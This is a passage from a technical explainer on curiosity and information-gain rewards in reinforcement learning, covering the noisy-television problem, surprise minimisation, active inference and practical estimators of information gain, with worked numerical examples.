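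Burda and colleagues suggest that the designers of these games also helped, by making them so that players who seek novelty progress. The agent could do worse than a random player when it explored badly or when the score had little to do with novelty, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

### The noisy television

The same study tested the effect of randomness in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only at the goal never found it. Adding prediction error to the reward typically let the agent learn to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

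A popular defence against noise also failed on the television. Some designers train the features by having a network guess which action led from one observation to the next, so that the features keep only what the agent can influence. Belikov recommends this as an easy workaround for noise. It can filter out static unrelated to the agent's actions, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent influences the picture by changing the channel but cannot predict what will appear.

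The noisy-television problem can also arise when nobody has added a source of noise to test for it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a prediction-error bonus to the score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The trained agent went back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so the prediction error never went away.

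Its average final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus and 8,152 for an agent with the paper's own bonus. That bonus is the error in predicting a fixed, randomly initialised network's output for the current observation. The same observation always gives the same output, so the agent has no random outcome to predict. The first agent's prediction-error bonus did help in Venture, where it scored 1,712, compared with 0 for the agent with no bonus.

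Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions, and researchers still test such remedies on artificial televisions. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, uses a grid of 900 cells, half of which show a new random pattern of 200 pixels each time the agent visits.

### A die that someone keeps throwing

Rewarding information gain removes the noise term, but what counts as noise depends on which unknown the designer chooses. In Belikov's example of the fair die, the unknown is the face the die currently shows, so all $\log_2 6$ bits of surprisal count as information gain on every throw. The same is true of the coin display if the agent's model treats the coin's current side as part of the hidden state.

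The result changes when the unknown is the rules. Suppose the agent thinks a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, and that a loaded die shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The first throw has an expected surprisal of 2.47 bits. All of this is information about the face, but only 0.09 bits is information about whether the die is loaded. Over any number of throws of the same die, the agent can expect to gain at most 1 bit about whether it is loaded, because that is its initial uncertainty.

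Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, observed the effect in a shooting game based on Doom. The agent stands in the middle of an arena and can turn and shoot at approaching monsters, but it sees only what is in front of it. An agent rewarded for information gain about the present state turned until a monster was close, then kept the monster in view without shooting it. The monster moved at random, so every frame resolved some uncertainty and the next movement created more. This behaviour would suit a tracking camera, but not an agent that should go on to learn something else.

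### Rewarding the absence of surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the sign. Their agent sees the state $s_t$ and receives the reward

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is a simple model of the states that the agent has visited so far in the current episode. The reward is high for familiar states. Over an episode, maximising it means keeping the entropy of the visited states low. The agent can also change what counts as familiar. For example, a robot that builds a shelter from the weather meets unfamiliar states at first, but after enough time indoors the shelter becomes the most predictable place it knows.

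In Tetris, new pieces keep falling, and a neglected board keeps changing as it fills up. An agent can avoid surprise by clearing rows, which keeps the board close to the few nearly empty states it knows well. After 3,000 rounds of training, an agent that avoided surprise played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty built more and more varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. In tests with simulated humanoid robots, those that avoided surprise learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, while those that sought novelty jumped off.

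Whether this reward produces skill depends on where the disorder comes from. Berseth and colleagues measured how much each kind of agent changed the entropy of the states it visited, compared with random play. In Tetris, seeking novelty raised the entropy by only 1.5, while avoiding surprise lowered it by 11.9. In Berzerk, an Atari game, seeking novelty raised it by 17.2 and avoiding surprise lowered it by 2.9. Disorder in Tetris arises on its own, so an agent needs skill to prevent it. In Berzerk, an agent has to act purposefully to see anything new but can avoid surprise by doing very little. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

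An agent can also seek and avoid surprise at the same time. In a game where enemies chase the agent, the only safe room lies behind doors whose positions change every episode. An agent that only avoided surprise did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. The two rewards don't cancel out, because the bonus measures novelty against all of training, while the penalty measures surprise against the current episode.

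### The dark room

An agent that sees only part of its environment can easily avoid surprise by not looking. According to the dark-room objection, an agent that tries to avoid surprise should therefore find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

Rhinehart and colleagues built an environment with an empty room and a busy one, where particles move until the agent stops them by "tagging" them. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings. When it was rewarded for unsurprising observations, it often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

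One defence of avoiding surprise is that low-entropy observations guarantee low-entropy hidden states. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute a proof of this to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, but object that it assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations. A dark room breaks that assumption because the view inside is the same whatever happens outside.

Their own answer is to measure entropy in the agent's beliefs about the hidden state rather than in its observations. Write $b_t$ for the belief at step $t$ and $\bar b$ for the average of these beliefs over an episode of $T$ steps. Then

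$$H(\bar b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(b_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t D(b_t\,\|\,\bar b)$$

The average belief has low entropy only if the agent is certain at most steps and its beliefs also stay much the same. Suppose a single particle jumps to one of four cells at random at every step, and the agent knows this. Ignoring the first few steps, three ways of behaving give these values in bits:

| Behaviour | Entropy of observations | Information gain per step | Average entropy of beliefs | Entropy of average belief |
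|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Follow the particle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises the entropy of its observations has no reason to leave the dark room. An agent that maximises information gain follows the particle but never stops it. Minimising the average entropy of beliefs does not favour stopping the particle over following it, and only minimising the entropy of the average belief does.

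This answer works only if the agent's model includes the particles. An agent that has never encountered one can sit in the dark and be certain about everything it knows of. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore paired the policy that seeks stability with a separate exploration policy. They rewarded the exploration policy for its estimated information gain about the rules and used its experience to train the world model.

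Of the several rewards compared for the second policy, one penalises the full entropy of the average belief. The preferred reward, IC2, is $-D(b_t\,\|\,\bar b)$, where $\bar b$ is the average belief over the episode so far. It penalises changes of belief but not uncertainty. In theory, this weakens the answer to the dark-room objection, because an agent that keeps the same uncertain belief at every step receives the highest possible reward, zero.

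IC2 did well in the experiments, however. Its agents found and stopped moving objects, and in the shooting game they usually kept turning in one direction and shot the monsters they met. The agent with the full penalty shot the monsters it could see at the start, then swung its view back and forth over the area it had just cleared, in effect making its own dark room. Rhinehart and colleagues think IC2 did better because it leaves the agent freer to explore.

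### Expected free energy

Another reply to the dark-room objection is that the agent should measure surprise against what it needs rather than what it is used to. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as forms of Bayesian inference, takes this approach. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the agent as having a built-in distribution $P(o)$ over the observations it "prefers", such as those of a healthy body temperature. An agent that expects to be well fed would therefore find it very surprising to go hungry in a dark room.

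The agent chooses plans with a low expected free energy, $G$. Write $Q(o)$ for the agent's forecast of what it will observe under a plan, and $I(O;S)$ for the information that the observation will give about the hidden state. For a single step,

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log_2 P(o)\big] - I(O;S)$$

The agent prefers a low $G$. The expectation term in $G$ is the expected surprisal of future observations, measured against the agent's preferences, so the agent avoids this kind of surprise. The information gain is another kind of surprise, and the agent seeks it because it is subtracted in $G$.

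Adding and subtracting $H(O)$, the entropy of the forecast, gives a second version:

$$G = D\big(Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\big) + H(O\mid S)$$

Active inference calls the divergence "risk" because it measures how far the forecast departs from the preferences. It calls the remaining entropy "ambiguity", which is the same irreducible noise as in the surprisal decomposition. Both versions assume the agent updates its beliefs exactly.

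Suppose an agent in the two-door problem can stay still and hear silence, or listen and hear "left" or "right". It has no preference among the three observations, so each has a preferred probability of one third. The table also includes listening with a useless ear that is right only half the time. All values are in bits:

| Plan | Surprisal against preferences | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | $G$ |
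|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Listen, 85% accurate | 1.585 | 0.390 | 0.585 | 0.610 | 1.195 |
| Listen, useless ear | 1.585 | 0 | 0.585 | 1 | 1.585 |

The agent listens if its ear works and has no reason to listen if it doesn't. But if the agent's preferred probability for silence is more than about 1.31 times that for each sound, silence has the lower $G$, and an agent that looks one step ahead stays still. The reply to the dark-room objection therefore works only if the designer chooses preferences that the dark room does not satisfy.

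### Where the search for information comes from

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, ask why a formula like this should contain information gain at all. They compare two ways of pursuing preferred observations. With an "evidence objective", the agent maximises the expected value of $\log P(o)$, so it aims for the observations it prefers most. With a "divergence objective", it tries to make the whole distribution of its future observations match $P(o)$, which means minimising the quantity that active inference calls risk. The two are related by

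$$D\big(Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\big) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\log_2 P(o)\big] - H(O)$$

A divergence objective is therefore an evidence objective plus a reward for varied observations. Since the entropy of the observations equals information gain plus noise, rewarding variety also rewards information. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the agent's search for information comes from this reward. They add that matching a distribution could explain some puzzling human choices. Given one option that wins 90% of the time and another that wins 10%, people often choose the weaker one about 10% of the time, although always choosing the stronger one would win more.

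The same equation shows that a divergence objective rewards noise as much as information. In the table, the good ear and the useless one have the same risk, 0.585 bits. Expected free energy distinguishes them only because it adds an ambiguity term, which cancels the reward for noise.

The argument applies only to information an agent seeks for its own sake, not to information that helps it earn an ordinary reward, such as what it learns by listening in the original tiger problem.

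### Keeping options open

An agent can also explore without any reward for surprise or information. Under the maximum occupancy principle, it tries to keep as many future paths of actions and states open as possible. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends this principle to hidden states and compares it with expected free energy. In the paper's simulations, the occupancy agent's reward at each step was the entropy of its choice of action, given its belief and what it could see. A dead agent has only one action, staying put, so its action entropy, and therefore its reward, stays at zero. This gives the agent a reason to stay alive even though nothing rewards survival directly.

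The test environment was a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with no energy died. In one version, each source switched between full and empty with probability 0.2 per step. The agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Elsewhere, its readings were random, with full and empty equally likely. The active inference agent had no preference among positions or energy levels, except that it tried to avoid zero energy.

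The active inference agent settled beside one of the two food sources, while the occupancy agent moved between them. The occupancy agent wandered widely when its energy was above about 15 and headed for food when it was lower. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also varied how strictly the active inference agent followed its best plan. Following the plan more strictly lengthened the agent's life but reduced the entropy of the positions it visited from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long and acted about equally randomly, the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

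This result is partly due to the design of the environment. Clear readings were available only at the food sources, and standing on one lowered the ambiguity by 1 bit at every step. The risk term in this version covers only position and energy, so the agent would benefit from the clear reading even if the food never changed and there was nothing left to learn. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely where uncertainty is spread over many parts of the environment.

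The occupancy agent's behavior also depends on its designer's choices. Kiefer argues that its apparent will to live comes from a constraint hidden in how the model defines actions and states. If the designer gave a dead agent several actions that had no effect, it could earn as much entropy as a living one. The general form of the principle also includes a weight on the entropy of what happens after each action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set this weight to zero in their simulations. If it were positive, the agent would also earn reward for random outcomes, and a noisy television could attract it again.

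## How is information gain estimated when the world model is learned?

An agent in the two-door problem can store its belief about the tiger as a single number. A neural network that predicts camera images may have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. If such a network is the agent's world model, a belief about the rules of the environment is a probability distribution over every combination of weights. To update it, Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of the observation,

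$$p(o)=\int p(o\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the weights together. The integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size.

Caron and colleagues describe two practical problems that follow. The agent would have to update its belief after every transition, and it would know the gain only after seeing the result, too late to help it choose the action. Expected gain avoids both problems, because it requires only predictions:

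$$g(a)=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\,p(o\mid\theta,a)\,]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(o\mid\theta,a))\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Both averages run over the weights the agent still considers plausible, so the designer needs a way to find those weights.

### Beliefs about the weights

Houthooft and colleagues introduced one solution in 2016, called VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). It replaces the exact belief with a simpler distribution that the computer can adjust to fit the data, a technique known as variational inference. A common choice gives each weight its own independent bell curve, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. After a transition, the agent adjusts the curves to $\mu_i'$ and $\sigma_i'$, and its reward is the KL divergence of the new curves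 from the old:

$$\sum_i\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i'}+\frac{\sigma_i'^2+(\mu_i'-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}-\frac12\right]$$

For example, a weight whose Gaussian distribution changes from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 contributes 0.17 nats, or about 0.24 bits, to the information gain.

This reward measures what the agent learns about the environment's rules, so random static stops earning a reward once the curves for the model's weights have settled. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as extremely computationally demanding because it updates the model for every new transition. Independent curves are also a crude description of a belief, because data often determine the sum of two weights without determining either one, and separate curves cannot represent that.

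### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed a simpler estimator in 2019. The designer trains several networks, called an ensemble, to make the same predictions from different random starting weights. With plenty of data, the networks come to predict much the same thing. Where data are scarce, their predictions differ. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

$$r=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_k\big[f_k(s,a)_i\big]$$

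where $f_k(s,a)_i$ is network $k$'s prediction of the $i$-th of the $d$ numbers that describe the next state. The agent can compute this before it acts. For random static, every network learns to predict the average picture, so the disagreement fades.

Variance is a proxy for the expected information gain about the rules. Caron and colleagues show that if the ensemble represents the agent's belief, the expected gain equals the disagreement between the networks' full predictive distributions, as measured by $g(a)$. For example, the agent that doubted its ear has two models. The good-ear model gives a probability of 0.745 that the second reading will match the first, and the useless-ear model gives 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.956 bits and the average entropy of the separate predictions is 0.910 bits, so the expected gain about the ear from the second reading is 0.047 bits.

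The variance reward does not account for observation noise. If the agent's uncertainty about the average outcome is Gaussian with variance $V$, and the outcome has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gain is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+V/\sigma^2)$. This is 0.5 bits when the noise variance equals $V$ but only 0.007 bits when it is 100 times larger, although the networks' predictions vary equally in both cases. An ensemble can also underestimate uncertainty, because networks with the same design may make the same wrong prediction about a place missing from their training data. Most of the extra computation comes from training and running several networks instead of one.

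### Beliefs about the next state

Mazzaglia and colleagues' own method, Latent Bayesian Surprise, avoids both the repeated updates and the ensemble by changing the unknown. One network reads the present state and the action and outputs a distribution $p(z\mid s,a)$ over a short list of numbers, $z$, that should summarise the next state. After the agent has seen the next state $s'$, a second network outputs a revised distribution $q(z\mid s,a,s')$. The reward is the KL divergence of the second distribution from the first, which needs no extra training step. A third network reconstructs the next state from $z$, and all three learn together by maximising

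$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(s'\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\beta$ is a weight the designer sets.

This reward measures information about a summary of the next state, whereas VIME and ensemble disagreement measure information about the rules. Information about a changing state may never run out, as the example of the thrown die showed. If $z$ recorded which of eight equally likely pictures had appeared, the agent would receive a reward of 3 bits every time.

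The training objective partly protects against rewarding noise, because it penalises the same divergence that the agent is rewarded for. The networks therefore tend to leave a random detail out of $z$ unless recording it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. How much they leave out depends on $\beta$ and on how the designer scores reconstructions, so the definition of the reward alone does not guarantee that it ignores noise.

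In one test by Mazzaglia and colleagues, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to a 1, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. By the end of training, Latent Bayesian Surprise and ensemble disagreement gave the two transitions nearly equal rewards, while prediction error still rewarded the random transition more.

Another test used the car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Mazzaglia and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the percentage that each agent visited. Two noisy versions added a number to the agent's observation and an action that replaced that number with a random one. While the agent used this action, the car froze in one version and rolled without power in the other.

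| Reward | Unknown | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian Surprise | Next state | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| VIME | Rules | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Rules | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prediction error | None | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random actions | None | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

The three information-based rewards did about as well as prediction error when there was no noise, and far better when there was. But the noise was a single number, which is much easier to leave out of $z$ than a screen full of moving pictures.

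### Measuring progress directly

Schmidhuber's learning progress needs no belief at all, because it rewards the improvement in the world model's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turn this idea into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the present one and the action. Its error $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual observation. The error model $g$ predicts how large this error would have been, on average, before the dynamics model's latest update. The reward is the difference:

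$$r_t=g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t$$

Suppose the old dynamics model typically had a squared error of 0.08 in some corridor and the updated one has 0.04. The reward is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a screen of static, both versions might have an error of about 0.25, so the average reward is zero, although a single frame may be closer to or further from the prediction than usual.

The second network requires only modest extra computation, much less than an ensemble. However, a pattern that the dynamics model is too slow or too simple to learn produces no progress, so the agent treats it like noise. The dynamics model also receives only the latest observation, so it cannot learn anything that requires memory, such as how a light depends on a switch the agent pressed ten steps ago.

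Hou and colleagues argue that the reward tracks information gain. They assume that each observation is the model's prediction plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the log-likelihood of the data falls by a constant $c$ for each unit increase in the log error. Under these assumptions, they prove that the reward is at least the information gain divided by $c$. They also prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the converse holds under one further condition.

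The theorem gives only a lower bound, which is weaker than the paper's description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. A less informative transition can still receive a larger reward than a more informative one. The theorem also averages the old error over every set of weights in the agent's prior belief, whereas the algorithm has a single old model and averages its errors over recent observations. The main evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

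In a test with handwritten digits, similar to one by Mazzaglia and colleagues, the rewards for the predictable and the random transitions both reached zero after about 150 training steps. A competing method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and gave higher rewards to the random transition in the meantime.

The second experiment used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one noisy version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most states in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. In the clean maze, a method that rewards states far in time from those already visited in the episode did best, with 1,276. Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 1,348 across the three versions, which implies about 1,270 in the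 clean maze.

Hou and colleagues also tested three Atari games, each with and without an idle action that showed random photographs. The agents received the game score as well as the intrinsic reward. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six cases. Adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs scored zero with them.

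A method that is robust to noise can explore less than other methods when there is no noise. In the car task without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 77% of the bins and ensemble disagreement covered 91%. With noise, they covered 67% and 61%, a small difference given how much the five runs of each method varied.

### Counting each lesson once

Many agents train their policies partly on imagined experience. The world model generates a short sequence of steps, called a rollout, and the agent learns which actions would earn the most reward in it. Plan2Explore, a method from 2020, rewards each imagined step according to how much the ensemble's predictions disagree. But the ensemble does not learn during the rollout, so the agent can keep returning to a state where the predictions disagree and collect the full reward every time. A real first visit would teach it most of what there is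 to learn there.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a reward called Conditional Information Gain. They start from the chain rule of mutual information. If $w$ is the unknown rules and $\mathcal{D}$ is all past data, then for a rollout of three steps, $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$I(w;x,y,z\mid\mathcal{D})=I(w;x\mid\mathcal{D})+I(w;y\mid x,\mathcal{D})+I(w;z\mid x,y,\mathcal{D})$$

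and longer rollouts follow the same pattern.

The information in a whole rollout is the sum of what each step adds to the information from earlier steps, so the reward for a step should count only what that step adds.

To estimate this part, Joseph and colleagues compare the pattern of disagreement at different steps. Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between network $k$'s prediction at step $t$ and the average prediction of the $M$ networks. Then

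$$K_{jt}=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\delta_k^{(j)}\cdot\delta_k^{(t)}$$

The entry $K_{tt}$ is the total disagreement at step $t$. When $K_{jt}$ is far from zero, the networks disagree in related ways at the two steps, so the result of one would help to settle the other. The reward is

$$r_t=\log\Big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2d-\mathbf{k}^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise in each of the $d$ predicted numbers, $\mathbf{k}$ lists the values of $K_{jt}$ for the earlier steps, and $\tilde K$ is the table of $K$ values among those steps with $\sigma^2d$ added along its diagonal. The subtracted term is the disagreement that the earlier steps already account for.

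In a rollout of two steps, each with a disagreement of 4 and with $\sigma^2d=1$, the first step earns $\log_2 5$, or 2.32. The second step also earns 2.32 if its disagreement is unrelated to the first's, but only $\log_2(5-16/5)$, or 0.85, if it exactly repeats the first. A repeated step still earns something because one noisy observation would not have removed all the uncertainty. A step on which the networks already agree earns $\log_2 1=0$.

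A small ensemble also limits how much information the agent can gain. If the agent believes that one of five networks is right, it can learn at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, and a single detailed observation may be enough to identify that network. Nothing would then be left to reward in the rest of the rollout. Joseph and colleagues address this by reducing the detailed relationship between each pair of steps to the single number $K_{jt}$. This raises the number of independent lessons that can be rewarded from 4 to 15, the full length of their rollouts, but the total is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the information gain. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

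Conditional Information Gain was tested on 12 tasks, six in simple grid worlds and six with simulated robots, with no external reward during exploration. In a chain of seven rooms, the agent reached the goal about ten times as often with this reward as with Plan2Explore, which used the same ensemble. In five tasks, one of the agent's own actions triggered random colour changes. In the three of these set in grid worlds, only the two methods that relied on the ensemble alone kept succeeding, and Conditional Information Gain did better than Plan2Explore in each. It also had the highest overall score across the 12 tasks, and its estimated chance of beating each rival method on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79.

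It did not perform best in every task. In a clean maze with locked and blocked doors, a reward for spreading visits widely produced about twice as many successes, though that advantage disappeared when the colours became random. In a table-top task with few objects, Plan2Explore finished exploring sooner.

The extra calculation adds less than 1% to the number of arithmetic operations and about 10% to the running time. But the computation it requires grows with the cube of the rollout's length, and Joseph and colleagues tested only rollouts of about 15 steps.

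### Learning without changing the weights

A sequence model trained on records from many environments can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. It takes the record so far, called its context, as input, and its predictions improve as the record grows. This ability, called in-context learning, suggests a way to measure how much the model learned from an observation that requires little computation. The model's predictions are compared with and without that observation in the context.

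Elmoznino and colleagues study when this works. In their setting, the agent sees the state $s_t$ but does not know the rules $\theta$, which stay fixed for an episode of $T$ steps. They assume that the model's prediction $\rho(s_t\mid h_t)$, given the history $h_t$ of earlier states and actions, is exactly what Bayes' rule would give. They compare three rewards. The first is surprisal, $-\log\rho(s_t\mid h_t)$.

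The second is a form of learning progress. It measures how much better the agent would have predicted $s_t$ if its belief about the rules had already taken $s_t$ into account. If $b_t$ is that updated belief, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{dl}}=\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_t}\big[p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\theta)\big]}{\rho(s_t\mid h_t)}$$

The third, which is new, adds up how much $s_t$ improves the predictions of everything that comes later. Here $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the history before step $t'$ with $s_t$ hidden:

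$$r_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\big[\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'})-\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'\setminus t})\big]$$

### Why predictions alone are not enough

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of these predictions equals the information gain on average in every environment where the next state depends partly on the present state and partly on chance.

Two agents can make the same prediction but expect to learn different amounts from the outcome. Suppose a display changes colour with probability $\theta$ at each step. One agent is certain that $\theta$ is 0.25, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Both assign probability 0.25 to a change at the first step, so a reward based only on that prediction has the same expected value for both. However, the first agent has nothing to learn about $\theta$, while the second expects to gain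 0.091 bits from that step.

A longer record would distinguish these two agents' beliefs, because the chance of two changes in a row is 0.0625 for the first agent and 0.085 for the second. But other pairs of beliefs would remain indistinguishable. The probability of any record of $Q$ states is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $Q-1$. The agent's prediction averages this polynomial over the belief, so it depends only on the averages of $\theta,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^{Q-1}$. However large $Q$ is, two beliefs can share all of these averages. Their information gains can still differ, because information gain also depends on the average entropy of a change with probability $\theta$, and that entropy is not a polynomial in $\theta$. The reward has the same average for both beliefs, so it is wrong for at least one of them whenever their information gains differ.

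The theorem does not say how large the error is. For surprisal, the error is the irreducible noise. For the third reward, Elmoznino and colleagues find

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t^{\text{sum}}]=I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)+I(s_t;s_{t+1}\mid\theta,h_t)-I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t,s_{t+1:T})$$

(leaving out the actions, which they treat as given). The first term is the information gain. The last term is the information $s_t$ would still add about the rules for someone who had seen all the later states. It shrinks to zero in long episodes if the later states determine the rules.

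The middle term does not shrink. It arises because knowing the present state helps to predict the next one, even for an agent that already knows the rules. If the display is known to change with probability 0.1, the agent has nothing left to learn about $\theta$, but seeing the present colour still gives it 0.21 bits per step on average.

In theory, the designer could remove this term by scoring only predictions of the distant future, when the environment's state no longer depends on $s_t$. But the gap between $s_t$ and the predicted steps would have to grow without limit, as would the length of the episode. The model would also have to average over all the unseen steps in between, which sequence models are not trained to do.

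The second reward requires predicting a transition again after it has happened, using the updated belief about the rules. An in-context learner generally cannot do this because it predicts only what comes after the latest state.

### When trials are independent

These obstacles disappear when each result depends only on the rules and the chosen action, as in many laboratory experiments. The designer can then compute the second reward by adding the latest result to the context and having the model predict the same experiment again. In the third reward, the middle term is zero because one result gives no information about the next once the rules are known.

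A coin that lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.4, each equally likely, shows how the two rewards compare with the true gain. The first flip gives an expected 0.091 bits of information about which probability is correct. The learning-progress reward averages 0.153 bits, which is too high because it tests the updated belief on the same flip that updated it. If only one more flip follows, the third reward averages 0.010 bits, which is too low because a single flip shows little of the improvement. This reward rises towards 0.091 bits as the number of later flips grows.

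Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the true gain always lies between the two averages in this setting. The argument about polynomials also applies to a coin, so no finite reward is exact even here, but the errors now vanish in the limit. The learning-progress reward becomes accurate only after many trials, when little information is left to gain. The third reward can be accurate from the start, given enough later trials.

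They trained policies on all three rewards in three environments with independent trials. In the first, the agent chose points on a square at which to measure an unknown smooth function drawn from a Gaussian process. The square was tiled like a checkerboard, with some tiles much noisier than others, so a good policy would measure on the less noisy tiles. As the policy trained on surprisal earned more reward, its measurements became steadily less useful for predicting held-out values of the function, as scored by log-likelihood, and it ended up worse than random measurement. The policies trained on the other two rewards did as well as one trained directly on the held-out score.

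The second environment was Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and receives counts of the correct colours and positions. The feedback contains no randomness, and all three rewards led to nearly optimal play. Elmoznino and colleagues then made one colour per game unreliable by replacing any guessed peg of that colour with a random one before computing the feedback. The surprisal policy then performed worse than random guessing, while the other two remained effective.

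The third, Alchemy, gave a similar result. The agent combined stones with potions to discover the rules that transform one stone into another. Surprisal worked well without noise, but did worse than random choice when one type of stone produced random results. The third reward gave the best results in this noisy version.

In the noisy versions of Mastermind and Alchemy, exact Bayesian inference took too much computation, so the sequence model that supplied the rewards was also used to score the final results. An error in that model could affect both the rewards and the scores. Elmoznino and colleagues also point out that the model learned from randomly chosen actions, whereas a curious policy soon makes choices that rarely occur at random. The model's predictions may be least reliable in the situations the policy seeks out. Surprisal adds all of this error to the reward, while the third reward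 compares two predictions from the same model, so errors that affect both equally cancel out.

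## Does a wide spread of observations mean a wide spread of hidden states?

Information gain, model disagreement and learning progress all measure what an agent learns, but sometimes the designer cares more about where the agent goes. The rescue robot should cover the whole terrain, even where it learns nothing new, because the wounded person could be anywhere.

Suppose the terrain has 36 cells and a run lasts 36 steps. The true-state entropy of the run depends on the share of steps the robot spends in each cell. It is $\log_2 36 \approx 5.17$ bits if the robot visits every cell once, 4.17 bits if it visits half the cells twice each, and zero if it never moves.

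The designer can compute this entropy for each run and average the results, or pool the visits from many runs and compute it once. A robot that started each run in a random cell and stayed there would have a pooled entropy of 5.17 bits but an entropy of zero in each run. A rescue depends on the single run. The best policy for a single run generally needs memory, because the robot must account for where it has already been.

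Because the robot cannot count its own visits, Zamboni and colleagues studied two proxies in two 2024 papers: the entropy of the robot's observations and the entropy of states sampled from its belief.

### Turning the camera

Designers calculate observation entropy in the same way, with sensor readings in place of cells. This requires no belief and no model of the environment, so they can apply existing methods for visible states unchanged. But Zamboni and colleagues point out that the rescue robot can raise its observation entropy just by turning its camera. If the robot stands still and divides its time equally among eight directions with eight different views, its observation entropy is 3 bits, while the entropy of its position is zero.

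This example also shows that the designer must decide which part of the state should vary. In the standard model, observations depend on the hidden state, so the state has to include the camera's direction. The spinning robot then has 3 bits of true-state entropy as well. To make it walk, the designer has to reward the entropy of its position alone.

### How much a noisy sensor can add

Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove a simple limit on how far observation entropy can overstate true-state entropy. Pick a step at random from many runs, and let $S$ be the hidden state at that step and $X$ the observation. The entropy of the pair is

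$$H(S,X) = H(S) + H(X\mid S)$$

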